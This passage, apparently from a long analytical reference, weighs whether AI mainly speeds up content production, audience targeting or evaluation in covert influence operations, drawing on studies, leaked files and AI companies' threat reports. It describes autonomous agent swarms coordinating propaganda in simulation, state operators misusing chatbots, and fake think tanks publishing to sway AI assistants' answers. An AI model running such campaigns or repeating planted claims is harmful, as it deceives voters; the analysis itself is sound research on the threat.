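In the rest of the article, Schroeder and colleagues predict that one operator could run thousands of personas, that these would map communities and slip into vulnerable ones, and that they might run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions at machine speed. People would then adjust their views to match what looked like agreement among many independent neighbours. Schroeder and colleagues describe their claims about these harms as conditional and say that platform design and other factors will shape what happens.

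Simulation provides some support for parts of the forecast. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes agents that were given only a goal and a list of teammates. Without human direction, they wrote their own posts, copied what worked for the others and echoed one another. The simulation had no real audience.

The main historical argument in the *Science* article concerns the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this to show the limits of cost, pace and learning in operations run by people, which AI can help to remove. That is a reasonable reading of a team of 400 working shifts. But unless something else changes, additional content will mostly reach the same 1% of users. Their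 forecast depends on swarms also becoming good at finding audiences and learning from them, so it is a broader claim than the production view and requires more conditions to hold.

### How much faster the whole job runs

Suppose the production view is right that writing is slow, and that AI makes it ten times faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect on the whole job:

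overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If a campaign takes 100 hours, 20 of them spent writing, and AI cuts the writing to 2 hours, the campaign takes 82 hours and runs about 1.22 times as fast. Even if the AI wrote instantly, the campaign would still take 80 hours and run only 1.25 times as fast.

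One reply is that AI now does more than write. Agents also plan, translate, open accounts, schedule posts and answer comments, so *p* is much larger than 20%. If *p* is 80%, the 100 hours shrink to 28, a speedup of about 3.6 times.

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 |

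The reply is good, and it changes the answer a lot, but it also changes the claim. An operator with a 3.6-fold gain got most of it from planning and account handling, so a shortage of writers was not its main constraint.

Nobody has published a measured value of *p* for an influence operation, but two cases offer some evidence. Even at five posts an hour, the slowest pace in Musser's sources, the Internet Research Agency's 1,000 pieces a week would take 200 hours, or five people working full time, and it had 400 staff. Either the count leaves out most of what they wrote, which is quite likely, or they spent most of their time on other things. DCWeekly suggests a higher value. If its staff worked the same hours before and after the switch to AI, and AI caused the whole rise in output, AI must have taken over at least 58% of the work, because no smaller share can yield a speed-up of 2.4. But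 the site exists to fill pages, which makes it an unusually favourable case for the view that content production is the constraint.

The hours that remain matter most for a military. In the 80% example, 20 of the 28 hours are untouched work. For SOCOM, much of that work would be the human oversight its spokesman promised, including officers' approval of what goes out. Slow approval nearly stopped the leaflet campaign in the Gulf War, and faster drafting would only have left more leaflets waiting for it. A state willing to let agents post unsupervised avoids this delay. Meta writes that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent hostile actors in general from automating fully, much as they do in legitimate companies.

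Amdahl's law describes how much AI speeds up a job operators can already do. It therefore misses a point in favour of the production view, which is that AI lets some operators do work they otherwise couldn't, such as a unit that needs Tagalog content but has no Tagalog speaker. Cheaper production may also decide whether small companies enter the business. C. Shawn Eib, who heads investigations at the research firm Alethea, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI has cut the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer these services.

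This benefit may be smallest in the places with the fewest linguists. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa with a close look at Mali and Ethiopia, suggests that gaps in languages and training data may limit fully autonomous operations there. It describes the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

### What operators did with cheaper content

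If content had been the limit, operators should have published much more of it once it became nearly free. Two Six Technologies, a US defence contractor, trained software to recognise fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and compared 2024, 2025 and 2026. Its report, *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, found that the accounts halved their posting over that period. Their number fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase.

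The operators seem to have used AI, but for other purposes. Among the pro-Russian accounts, the share of original posts with images more than quadrupled, and the median account went from using two languages to six. Many accounts also began to post more slowly and to go quiet for long stretches, as people do when they sleep. The company thinks the operators were trying to stand out from the mass of AI material and to avoid the platforms' bot detection. If so, easily produced content has made attention scarcer for everyone, including propagandists.

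The evidence covers one platform and leaves out accounts set up to push a single story, as well as any that never mention Russia, Ukraine or China. An agent-run network posing as American voters could easily fall outside it. The company also sells its services to governments that worry about this problem, though a finding that the enemy is posting less is unlikely to help its sales.

The extra images and languages were gains in production that the operators presumably thought worthwhile, but they did not bring most of the accounts an audience. In all three years, the typical account got one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year, each with tens of thousands of followers, which averaged 17 to 22 responses a post. Some of those responses came from other fake accounts.

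## The view that reaching the right audience is the constraint

Some accounts improve their posts and still find no audience. This suggests a second explanation for the record of influence operations, that operators always had enough to say but lacked people who would listen.

The older cases fit this view well. In Vietnam, defections fell between 1966 and 1968 even as the number of leaflets grew. Some Afghan villagers were too afraid of the Taliban to report bombs, and Russian censors kept blocking the surrender project's websites, problems that better writing would not have fixed.

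Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, applied the argument to AI in May 2024, when the company published its first report on operations it had banned. The five operations had used its models to write comments in several languages, invent biographies for fake accounts and fix code. Nimmo told NPR (*In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*) that the new tools had not solved "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". AI gave the operations more text and better translations, he argued, but no way to put that text in front of people so that it seemed credible. Some posts from Spamouflage, a large Chinese network, drew replies only from other fake accounts in the same network. In other cases, the few real people who responded called the posts fake.

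Nimmo's employer sells the models in question, so it has an interest in finding that they gave propagandists little help. But Meta reached a similar conclusion that week from its own data. Nimmo also cautioned that the finding might not last, because operations that fail for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them".

DiResta, writing in October 2026, likewise treats production and persuasion as separate questions and considers only the first settled. Her opening examples are Iranian state propagandists, who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft campaign doctrine and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova, who used it to produce articles. Using AI for this kind of desk work may save an office a great deal of time without bringing it any new readers.

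### Who had the Russian tweets in their feeds

The best evidence on audiences comes from the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign during the 2016 US election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a YouGov survey of 1,496 American Twitter users who had agreed to share their account names. YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The study also collected eight months of posts and retweets from every account they followed, 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those that came from accounts Twitter had since identified as Russian.

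An "exposure" in this study is a tweet that could have appeared in someone's feed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the person scrolled down far enough to see it.

Scaled up to the country, the study's figures imply that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian tweet in their feeds, but exposure was very uneven. One percent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. The study's totals imply that those 15 people averaged well over 100 Russian tweets a day in their feeds, while the least exposed 90% of the sample averaged about ten in eight months.

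Those ten tweets also appeared among many others. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 Russian tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

The heavily exposed people were also the wrong ones to persuade. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of them presumably intended to vote for Donald Trump already. (Few had chosen the Russian accounts. By election day, 75 to 80% of exposures came through retweets by ordinary accounts that people followed.)

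Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure changed more between April and November. They found no meaningful relationship for views on eight policy issues, for how far apart people thought the candidates were, or for votes. For nearly all the attitude measures, they could rule out an effect larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. For votes, their best estimate was that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78.

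Even the top of that range, a rise of 0.78 points, would have been too small to overturn Trump's 0.77-point win in Wisconsin. The range applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults, so the rise across a whole electorate is about 0.16 points. A voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, but doubling the figure still gives less than half of Trump's lead.

The study did not assign the tweets at random, so people exposed to more of them differed in other ways, and comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes only some of those differences. The researchers relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts and could not check it. They did not examine images and videos, other platforms, or the hacking of Democratic emails. They also point out that the campaign may have done most of its damage by convincing Americans that it had worked.

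The study's most important limit here is that its estimates depend heavily on a small group of committed Republicans, so they don't show how the same tweets would have affected undecided voters. The Internet Research Agency may have written persuasive material but sent it to people who already agreed with it, or the material might not have persuaded any audience. The study shows that the campaign reached few people who might have changed their minds, as the targeting view predicts, but it doesn't show that better targeting would have made the campaign work.

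### What it costs to persuade one voter

A more direct way to compare the stages is to put a price on each. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, began from a distinction made by the political scientist John Zaller, that a voter has to receive a message before they can accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because they pay people to read the message. The cost of a real campaign depends on both:

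cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to watch or talk / chance that doing so changes their view

In their first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by roughly 13 percentage points immediately afterward. About a month later, the effect of each was roughly 5 points. The researchers used the 5-point effect for their estimate, so about one conversation in 20 changes a mind for at least that long.

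They then ran small trials to find out what it costs to start a conversation. They bought adverts on Meta inviting people to chat, ran the adverts again with a $1 payment, and priced recruitment through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. They used YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip as the comparison.

| Way of reaching the voter | Cost per person who watches or talks | Assumed chance of changing their view | Cost per persuaded voter |
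|---|---|---|---|
| Unskippable YouTube advert | $0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | $100 |
| Meta advert inviting a chat | $3.68 | 1 in 20 | $74 |
| Meta advert plus $1 payment | $2.64 | 1 in 20 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 1 in 20 | $48 |

Running the AI model accounted for about 5 cents of the $3.68 in the second row. A free model would have cut the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $73, while adverts that produced twice as many conversations for the same money would have cut it to about $37. These figures support the targeting argument because nearly all the money goes on getting someone to talk.

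A chatbot that was twice as persuasive would also cut the cost to $37, so persuasion still matters. The calculation shows only that making the content more cheaply is worth almost nothing, because it is already cheap.

Money may not be the tightest limit either. In the paid Meta trial, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 of them, under 1%, said at least two things to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that reaching 130 million Americans this way, half the country's adults, would persuade about 57,000 voters. That would cost around $4 million at the trial's prices, which many governments could afford, but it would persuade fewer than one in 2,000 of the people reached. The researchers suspect that even 57,000 is optimistic, because people respond better to adverts from a university, like those in the trial.

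The comparison with video is shakier than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in real life, and the median answer was 14%. They applied the lowest answer, 1%, to the advert and made no such deduction for the chatbot. With the median answer, the YouTube advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, roughly a tenth of the price of the chatbot recruited through Meta. They acknowledge this imbalance, and they also found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid Prolific users had. So I would not put much weight on the claim that chatbots are cheaper. The finding that access accounts for most of a chatbot's cost still holds under any of these changes.

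A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who gives a different answer about tuition fees, which is far from casting a different vote. The university could advertise under its own name, whereas a covert foreign operator would have to buy adverts under a false one and risk being detected by the platform.

### Aiming at one decision

If most of the public is expensive to reach and hard to move, an operator might do better with a very small audience. Major Joseph Augello, a US Army PSYOP officer, makes a strong version of this argument in *Targeting Decisions* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He argues that American PSYOP should start from the decision it wants an adversary to make. In his view it has the capabilities to do this, but it organises its work around tools such as cyber operations or electronic warfare.

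Augello's method has planners ask when the adversary will make a decision, what criteria it will use, and what information feeds those criteria. In an extended version of one of his cases, enemy doctrine tells a unit to hold its position until its supplies fall below a set level. The decision is whether to withdraw, the formal criterion is the supply level, and the information is the fuel and ammunition reports that reach headquarters. Augello warns that the actual commander may hold on past the threshold out of determination or for political reasons, which would surprise planners who had read only the doctrine.

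He divides the path from event to decision into whatever observes the event, whatever carries the report, and the people who interpret it. He thinks the interpreters often matter most. An enemy staff can have accurate data and still decide badly because it misread the data or gave it too little priority.

This approach avoids the problem that most of the 2016 tweets had, because a headquarters already pays attention to its own reconnaissance reports. Producing more content hardly matters, since one report at the right moment could be enough. The hard parts are intelligence and access, because planners have to learn how a particular group of officers thinks and find a way into what they read.

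Augello admits that the idea is not entirely new, and he gives no example of an operation in which it worked. His article is good evidence that a serving officer sees targeting as the weak point, but it gives readers no way to estimate how much improved targeting would help.

### Profiling individuals: the GoLaxy files

AI might help reach ordinary people with some of that precision. In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* puts them at 399 pages. Goldstein and Benson later published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others could examine it.

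The two researchers described the files in a New York Times essay, reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025). They wrote that GoLaxy builds psychological profiles of social media users and sets AI personas to talk to them in terms that suit their values and vulnerabilities. They called this operational and "already reshaping" how opinion can be manipulated on a large scale. GoLaxy told the Times that it had not built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and that it had not supported activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan.

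The files are a mix of sales scripts, design documents and plans, so it is important to separate what the company had from what it hoped to sell.

| Capability | What the files contain | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | A script that counts several hundred humanlike accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram | Built, by the company's own count |
| Finding the key people in a debate | More than 3,000 participants and 100 opinion leaders picked out from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users | Probably built, though the figures are from a sales pitch |
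| Records on named people | Data on 117 members of Congress, over 2,000 other American figures and over 5,000 Taiwanese accounts | Collected, according to Goldstein and Benson; the company denies collecting data on US officials |
| Personal profiles | A design for pages showing an account's activity, keywords and topics | Designed |
| AI personas that converse and adapt to one person | Descriptions, with no sample conversations | Advertised |

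The design document describes a more modest system than the essay does, something like a contacts database with charts. Its tables have columns for an account's name, location, birthday, email address and follower count, but none for values, emotions or vulnerabilities. It also reserves detailed topic analysis for media accounts and important people. Other parts of the company may have gone further, since the scripts claim an early ability to profile the psychology of groups.

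The sales scripts should also be read with caution. In one, the company says it found its 3,000 participants by studying two events, the Hong Kong security law and a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state. In the other, it gives the same totals for the security law alone. The only result it claims in the first script is "a certain political effect" in the relevant departments of the Chinese state, which were its customers.

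The company's admissions are more believable than its boasts, because a company asking for money has little reason to invent weaknesses. In one script, it tells officials from the Academy that foreign platforms police accounts strictly, that building up fake accounts there takes a great deal of money and technical work, and that its team has taken only the first step of a long march. These admissions do also help it argue for more funding. The scripts seem to date from around 2020, so the number of accounts could have grown a lot since.

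More recent evidence suggests the same problems remained. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund report, Ohlberg (2026) writes that the accounts named in the files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems in this industry still seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy struggled to create fake people on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, it had made each persona behave like one consistent person, but this made it harder to run large numbers of them.

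Ohlberg's account of the wider industry supports the targeting view more strongly than anything in GoLaxy's pitch. Thousands of Chinese government offices create steady demand for companies that monitor and steer discussion at home, where the state can both flood a conversation with comments and censor it. Abroad it generally cannot censor, and GoLaxy calls Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments". The companies have the same software and staff abroad, but they lose control of the channel. They also lose fluency in the language, a problem that Ohlberg expects generative AI to ease.

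The files suggest that choosing an audience is now easier than reaching it. With a team of about 50, GoLaxy could compile a list of 3,000 people from public posts. Getting a believable stranger into those people's conversations was harder. Whether a message tailored to one person then works better than a good general one is a separate question for experiments.

### Ways around the bottleneck

The best objection to Nimmo's argument is that AI might itself become the distribution system. Chen and colleagues had to pay people to talk to a chatbot, but in March 2025 the leading chatbots already had an estimated 121 million daily users, who started the conversations themselves. The researchers expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and grow attached to them. An operator who could influence what an AI companion tells its users would not have to win their attention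 or trust first.

Operators may be able to do this without owning the chatbot. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper by Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US intelligence office that tracked foreign influence, reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated claims from it. Brandt argues that this gives a story more credibility than any social media post could. That seems plausible, but nobody has reported how many voters asked the tools about the accusation or what they thought of the answers.

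Some operators already seem to be writing for machines. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm created while working for the Israeli government. It published more than 100 reports without bylines in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. If that works, the volume of text would matter again, because machines don't get bored. The view that production is the constraint would then be right, but for a different reason than its supporters originally gave.

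States with large media organisations may have a head start here. The news site Tech Policy Press reports on a *Nature* article about how state control of the media can influence the output of language models, with a focus on China. The article's results suggest that spending on state media also gives states influence over models. Broadcasters and news agencies publish a great deal of text, which models learn from. State media can also work alongside fake accounts. DiResta told Georgetown's McCourt School that Russian outlets had embedded, as evidence, tweets from journalists whom Russian troll factories had invented.

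A government that owns a channel still needs its audience to trust the channel. If people believed its broadcaster, the government would have less need of fake accounts. Reaching people through chatbots is attractive because it hides where a claim came from.

Good AI writing might also get an operator into outlets that readers already trust, because an editor who would have rejected clumsy English may accept a competent article from a stranger. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes an Iranian operation that planted articles in such outlets under false bylines.

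Operators can also buy access to an audience. The Russians spread the Storm-1516 stories about Zelenskyy's yachts and jewellery through social media influencers, using them much as advertisers do. Jackson and Hendrix quote Darren Linvill explaining that the influencers placed each story in communities that already wanted to believe it, until real people were repeating it. A story about a Bugatti needs very little writing, so I'd count this case in favour of the targeting view. It also shows that an operator can solve the distribution problem with old methods and no AI.

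### Evidence that could decide it

The cleanest test would vary the message and the channel separately. A health ministry could do this openly with a vaccination campaign. It would write one version of the message the usual way and another with AI, then randomly assign each village to receive one version, either from an unfamiliar account or through a trusted local radio station. If the targeting view is right, changing the channel should raise vaccinations much more than changing the text. If the AI version does nearly as well from the unfamiliar account as from the station, then good writing can find an audience without a trusted channel, which would count against Nimmo's argument.

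Evidence on covert campaigns would have to come from platforms. The Iranian network that Meta removed in 2026 had 35 accounts with nearly 80,000 followers in total, which is the recent fact hardest to reconcile with the view that AI doesn't help with distribution. How much it counts against that view depends on how many of the followers were American voters who might change their minds, and on whether the operators gained them with AI content or had bought or inherited them, both of which Meta could check.

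Testing the chatbot objection requires different data. Researchers can ask chatbots the same questions before and after an operator plants a story and count how often the false claim comes back, but only the companies have the logs that show how many real users ask those questions. Even if chatbots repeat a story in half of all tests, it has reached nobody through them if no voter has asked about it.

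## The view that evaluation is the constraint

An operator who ran the health ministry's experiment would know which text and channel to use next time. Influence operators face that choice in every campaign and usually have to guess. According to a third view, this guesswork is the constraint, because better writers and better audience lists help only if someone can tell they are better.

Suppose an operator runs two messages. One moves 2% of its readers towards the desired view, and the other annoys people and moves 2% away from it. The net effect is zero, and would still be zero with ten times as many posts. An operator who knew this could drop the second message and have a working campaign the same day without writing anything new.

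Gains from testing also compound. If each round produced a message 10% more effective than the last, ten rounds would multiply the original effect by about 2.6.

### Steps without a method

In the summer of 2022, Colonel Jeremy Mushtare took charge of "information advantage" at a major US Army command in the Indo-Pacific. One of his first jobs, he writes in *MOE as a Chimera* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), was to tell the command whether a large exercise with a partner country had worked. His staff relied on tools that collect social media posts and news stories and estimate their sentiment. Midway through the exercise, an incident involving Taiwan dominated world news. The staff reported that the exercise had "limited impact" because the crisis had drowned it out online.

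Mushtare thinks they were wrong, because intelligence and diplomatic reports suggested that the exercise was influencing the partner and complicating an adversary's plans. He may be right, but he is also judging from incomplete reports, and he mentions no baseline. The command had no agreed way to choose between the two readings, which is his main complaint.

Joint Publication 5-0, the main American planning manual, lists six steps for assessment. Staff choose an approach, write a plan, collect information, analyse it, report the results and adapt the campaign. Mushtare objects that the manual leaves the hard parts to professional judgement, including which signs of change to look for and how to analyse them. A more detailed manual adds templates and sample products but doesn't teach staff how to develop their own. He contrasts this with the assessment of bomb damage, which the military assigns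 to specialists with dedicated collection and validated methods.

Most of the large headquarters he has in mind have no post for an assessor. The work falls to officers with other duties or to the staff's operations research analyst, and a staff typically has only one. Commands hire different vendors whose tools are incompatible. Staff also keep drawing up new baselines, so no record is long enough to show a trend.

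This is one officer's account, with one anecdote, and he says he isn't proposing a new method. But people inside PSYOP had made similar complaints about ten years earlier. Holzmann and O'Connell's *Falling Short in Measures of Effectiveness* gives the example of a team that hands out 500 handbills in each of two cities every Wednesday for a month, asking people to report crime to an emergency number. Such a team, they write, often reports 4,000 handbills as its measure of effectiveness.

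They also explain why audiences end up too broad to measure. Approval for a series is slow, so staff ask for one broad audience so that they can message anyone in it. If a campaign then wins over half the audience and puts off the other half, the average doesn't change and the staff learn nothing about either. Any useful results end up on a shared drive, "in a folder within a folder within a folder".

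### The audience that never saw the message

Major Kara Masick, the assessor who defended the covert accounts in Unheard Voice against their critics, lists twelve confessions in her Information Professionals Association essay. The first is that she expected too much. An operation's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A chemist can treat one of two identical test tubes and compare them, but an operator has no identical second audience for comparison.

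She borrows three conditions for cause and effect from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. The cause must come before the effect, the two must be related, and there must be no other plausible explanation. Operators can often meet the first two conditions but not the third. A public health agency that was promoting handwashing when Covid-19 arrived would have the same problem, because the pandemic could also explain any increase in handwashing.

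Sometimes the rival explanation for a change in opinion is another operation by the same government. CREST's *Estimating the Effects on the UK of State Information Influence*, from a British security research centre, notes that Russia runs several operations against the UK at once, with different methods and targets. If British opinion shifted, each Russian contractor could claim that its own operation was the cause.

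Randomised field experiments would deal with most of this, but Masick suspects policy would restrict them. As a fallback, she suggests reasoning like a computer help desk, which lists possible causes of a fault and asks which is most likely. She also recommends Bayesian statistics, which updates a probability as evidence arrives.

For example, before a leaflet campaign starts, the staff might put the chance that the leaflets work at 20%. Tips from villagers then rise, and the staff judge such a rise to be three times as likely if the leaflets work as if they don't. That raises the chance that the leaflets work to 43%. This expresses a partial answer honestly, and a commander can act on it. But the result depends on who does the estimating, because the "three times" is the staff's own judgment. If they had chosen "six times", the result would have been 60%.

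### How many people it takes

Even with a proper comparison group, small effects are very hard to see. Suppose half of a population supports the government and a campaign aims to raise that share. The staff survey one group that received the messages and one that didn't. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one that isn't there. The number of people they need is roughly:

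people per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the starting share and *d* is the size of the shift. The 16 comes from requiring the shift to be about 2.8 times the typical chance error in the difference between two groups. (Squaring 2.8 gives nearly 8, and it doubles because both groups have errors.)

For a one-point shift from 50%, this is 16 × 0.25 / 0.01², or 40,000 people in each group. A two-point shift takes 10,000 per group, and a ten-point shift only 400.

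The Afghan surveys that Munoz of RAND described were much smaller. The table shows what each could have detected if half its sample had received the messages.

| Survey | People interviewed | Smallest shift it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| National poll | about 1,500 | 7 points |
| Men in Helmand and Kandahar | 552 | 12 points |
| One officer's own interviews | about 200 | 20 points |

These figures are generous because interviewers in a war zone usually talk to several people in each village they can reach, and neighbours tend to give similar answers. With ten interviews per village and a correlation of only 0.05 between neighbours' answers, 1,500 interviews give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

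Many people in the "messaged" group will also have missed the message. If a leaflet persuades 2% of the people who notice it, but only one person in five notices it, it persuades 0.4% of the whole group. Detecting an effect that small takes 250,000 people per group. A survey that finds no effect in these conditions rules out little more than a very large effect.

Staff can detect an effect with fewer people if they measure rare behaviour instead of common opinions. If 1% of people would normally report a bomb and the campaign raises that to 2%, about 2,400 people per group are enough, because random variation is much smaller for a share near zero than for one near half. This helps explain why doctrine insists on behaviour, though staff still need a comparison group.

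The same arithmetic also weakens the evaluation view. In the example at the start of this reference, 20,000 people noticed the messages, and the operator could gain 20 extra people per round by knowing that one version moved 4% of them and the other 2%. If opinion starts evenly divided, telling the two versions apart takes about 10,000 interviews for each, so the operator would have to interview all 20,000 people to gain 20 in the next round. Testing makes sense only if the operator will reuse the better message many times or on a much larger audience, or if it can observe people's reactions without interviewing them.

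### Grading your own work

The people who run a campaign usually report on it too, as with Leonie in Afghanistan and the WebOps contractor. Holzmann and O'Connell describe PSYOP soldiers who feel they have to defend the money already spent. Some skew the data until the series looks effective, and others claim credit for data unrelated to the messages.

Reported results can be too favorable even if nobody lies. Suppose a contractor tests ten messages against a comparison group, and none of them has any effect. By the usual statistical standard, each message has a one in 40 chance of appearing to work through luck, so there is a 22% chance that at least one will. If the contractor chooses which results to pass on, any message that appeared to work goes into the report.

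Honest evaluation can also cost a unit funding. Cole Livieratos, an Army officer who studies how the military manages influence work, writes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* that Congress cut the Pentagon's information operations budget by 74% between 2009 and 2015. Lawmakers questioned whether the military should do this work at all and complained that its spending was hard to track. A congressional staff member compared the programmes to "weak gazelles", easy to pick off because they had no powerful protector. Influence units compete for money with units that can count destroyed ships, so they have little reason to pay for a study that may well find "no detectable effect".

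The same thing happens in the private sector. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to write comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. It then used ChatGPT to write statistical analyses of the campaign and sales pitches based on it, probably for its current client and future ones. None of the comments OpenAI found online had received more than single-digit replies, likes or shares.

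Masick would staff her separate assessment unit with experienced operators. Holzmann and O'Connell want something similar and point to the testing detachment in Afghanistan, which employed contracted behavioural scientists. They say it did its job "very successfully" but present none of its results.

A separate unit would remove the most direct conflict of interest. Masick's version would still have a stake in the success of military influence work as a whole, which she counts as an advantage. It would probably be quite good at telling which of two leaflets worked better, but less likely to conclude that leaflets in general were a waste of money.

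### The Social Design Agency marks its own homework

The Russian contractor behind Doppelgänger had better measures on paper than many of the American programmes. Besides its targets for far-right parties, it wanted 55% of Germans and more than 44% of the French to be unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory over Russia, according to Laine and Morozova. Pollsters can track these attitudes, but as with the party targets, nothing linked them to the contractor's own work.

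Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, studied the leaked files and discussed them in *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). The agency had a little over 100 staff, 20 to 25 of whom monitored the press, Telegram and social media in the target countries. Staff usually took a screenshot of each comment right after posting it and logged the comment in a spreadsheet. So the agency kept careful records of its output and had people who could watch for a response.

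The agency showed its funders how notorious it was. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about its work. In more than one document, staff boasted about being exposed before they gave any figures for what they had done. The first sentence of the promotional video they made for Vladimir Putin's office used the name "Doppelganger", which came from the people who exposed the campaign. Rid infers that these documents were meant to impress the Kremlin, since the agency didn't publish them.

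Press coverage of the campaign was also the only effect the agency could prove. The baseline was zero, because no one would have covered Doppelgänger had it not existed, and Western journalists and researchers did the attribution for free.

Rid makes a related point with a thought experiment about the 2016 US election. If nobody had ever exposed the Internet Research Agency or the Russian military intelligence officers who leaked emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign, the officers could still have proved success to their superiors by pointing to weeks of news about the emails. The Internet Research Agency would have had only its engagement figures, which were unimpressive.

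He says the Social Design Agency got a lot of press for a company of its size, and that Western fear of it made it more effective. But he refuses to take its claims of credit as evidence, because its internal record-keeping is so shallow. Laine and Morozova quote one such claim from a September 2023 meeting, where Sofia Zakharova, who works in Putin's administration, boasted that "the Americans" had published the team's invented story about child abductions. The agency also mostly amplified arguments that Americans and Europeans were already having, so it's hard for anyone, including the agency, to work out what it added.

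The Lund study by Pamment and Tsurtsumia, which the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency published in 2025, fits Rid's reading. But both appear to have worked from the same leak, so the study is weaker confirmation than it looks.

A newer plan suggests that the reporting habits haven't changed much. *Projects 2026*, the Khodorkovsky blog's translation of another leaked document from the agency, opens with a fake think tank. The progress it records is a website whose English version has launched, with German, French and Spanish to follow.

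These files support the evaluation view only in part. The agency could have commissioned a decent study, but it had no reason to want one. The Kremlin needed to know whether the work was effective, but it was getting its information from the agency it was paying. Rid says the same thing happened during the Cold War, when people in the business overstated how easily they could measure their effect and later admitted they had done it to get money and promotions.

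### Work reports from China

Outsiders can read some Chinese operators' internal reports because the operators asked ChatGPT to write or polish them. In 2025, OpenAI banned a network that had posted comments on TikTok and X and drafted a performance review. One user claimed to work for China's Propaganda Department, which OpenAI couldn't confirm. As OpenAI describes it, the review covered the operators' effort, including timelines, platforms and account maintenance, and began with instructions to log into each account and check that it worked.

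Engagement figures would not have helped the reviewers much either. The network wrote 220 comments for one TikTok video, which displayed 199. Most of the displayed comments would therefore have come from the network's own staff, so the total was poor evidence that the video had started a discussion.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians, written by someone linked to Chinese law enforcement. The writer claimed in one report that 300 operators were working in a single province, and mentioned more than 100 tactics across the reports. In one update, the writer recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts had received over 300 shares or comments.

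That is a success rate below 0.3%, and someone wrote it down in an official report, which is more candid than anything Rid describes from the Russian files. It still gives the unit very little to learn from. Spread over 100 tactics, 150 successes come to one or two each, so staff couldn't tell a good tactic from a lucky one. (Some of the tactics didn't involve posting at all.)

Harassment is easier to measure because some of its results, such as a restricted account, are visible and can be dated, as a soldier's surrender can. The author claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies until X restricted his account. OpenAI found that the account was restricted in November 2025 but could not confirm why.

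OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. In a work report about Facebook, they proposed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences, combined with paid adverts, which is close to what proponents of the evaluation view recommend. Most of the posts that OpenAI found from this network and a second Chinese one drew little or no response, so the operators either hadn't started testing or hadn't found anything that worked.

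These documents are a skewed sample. People polish reports that their superiors or clients will read, and they might never enter a franker assessment into an American chatbot.

### When better knowledge would not help

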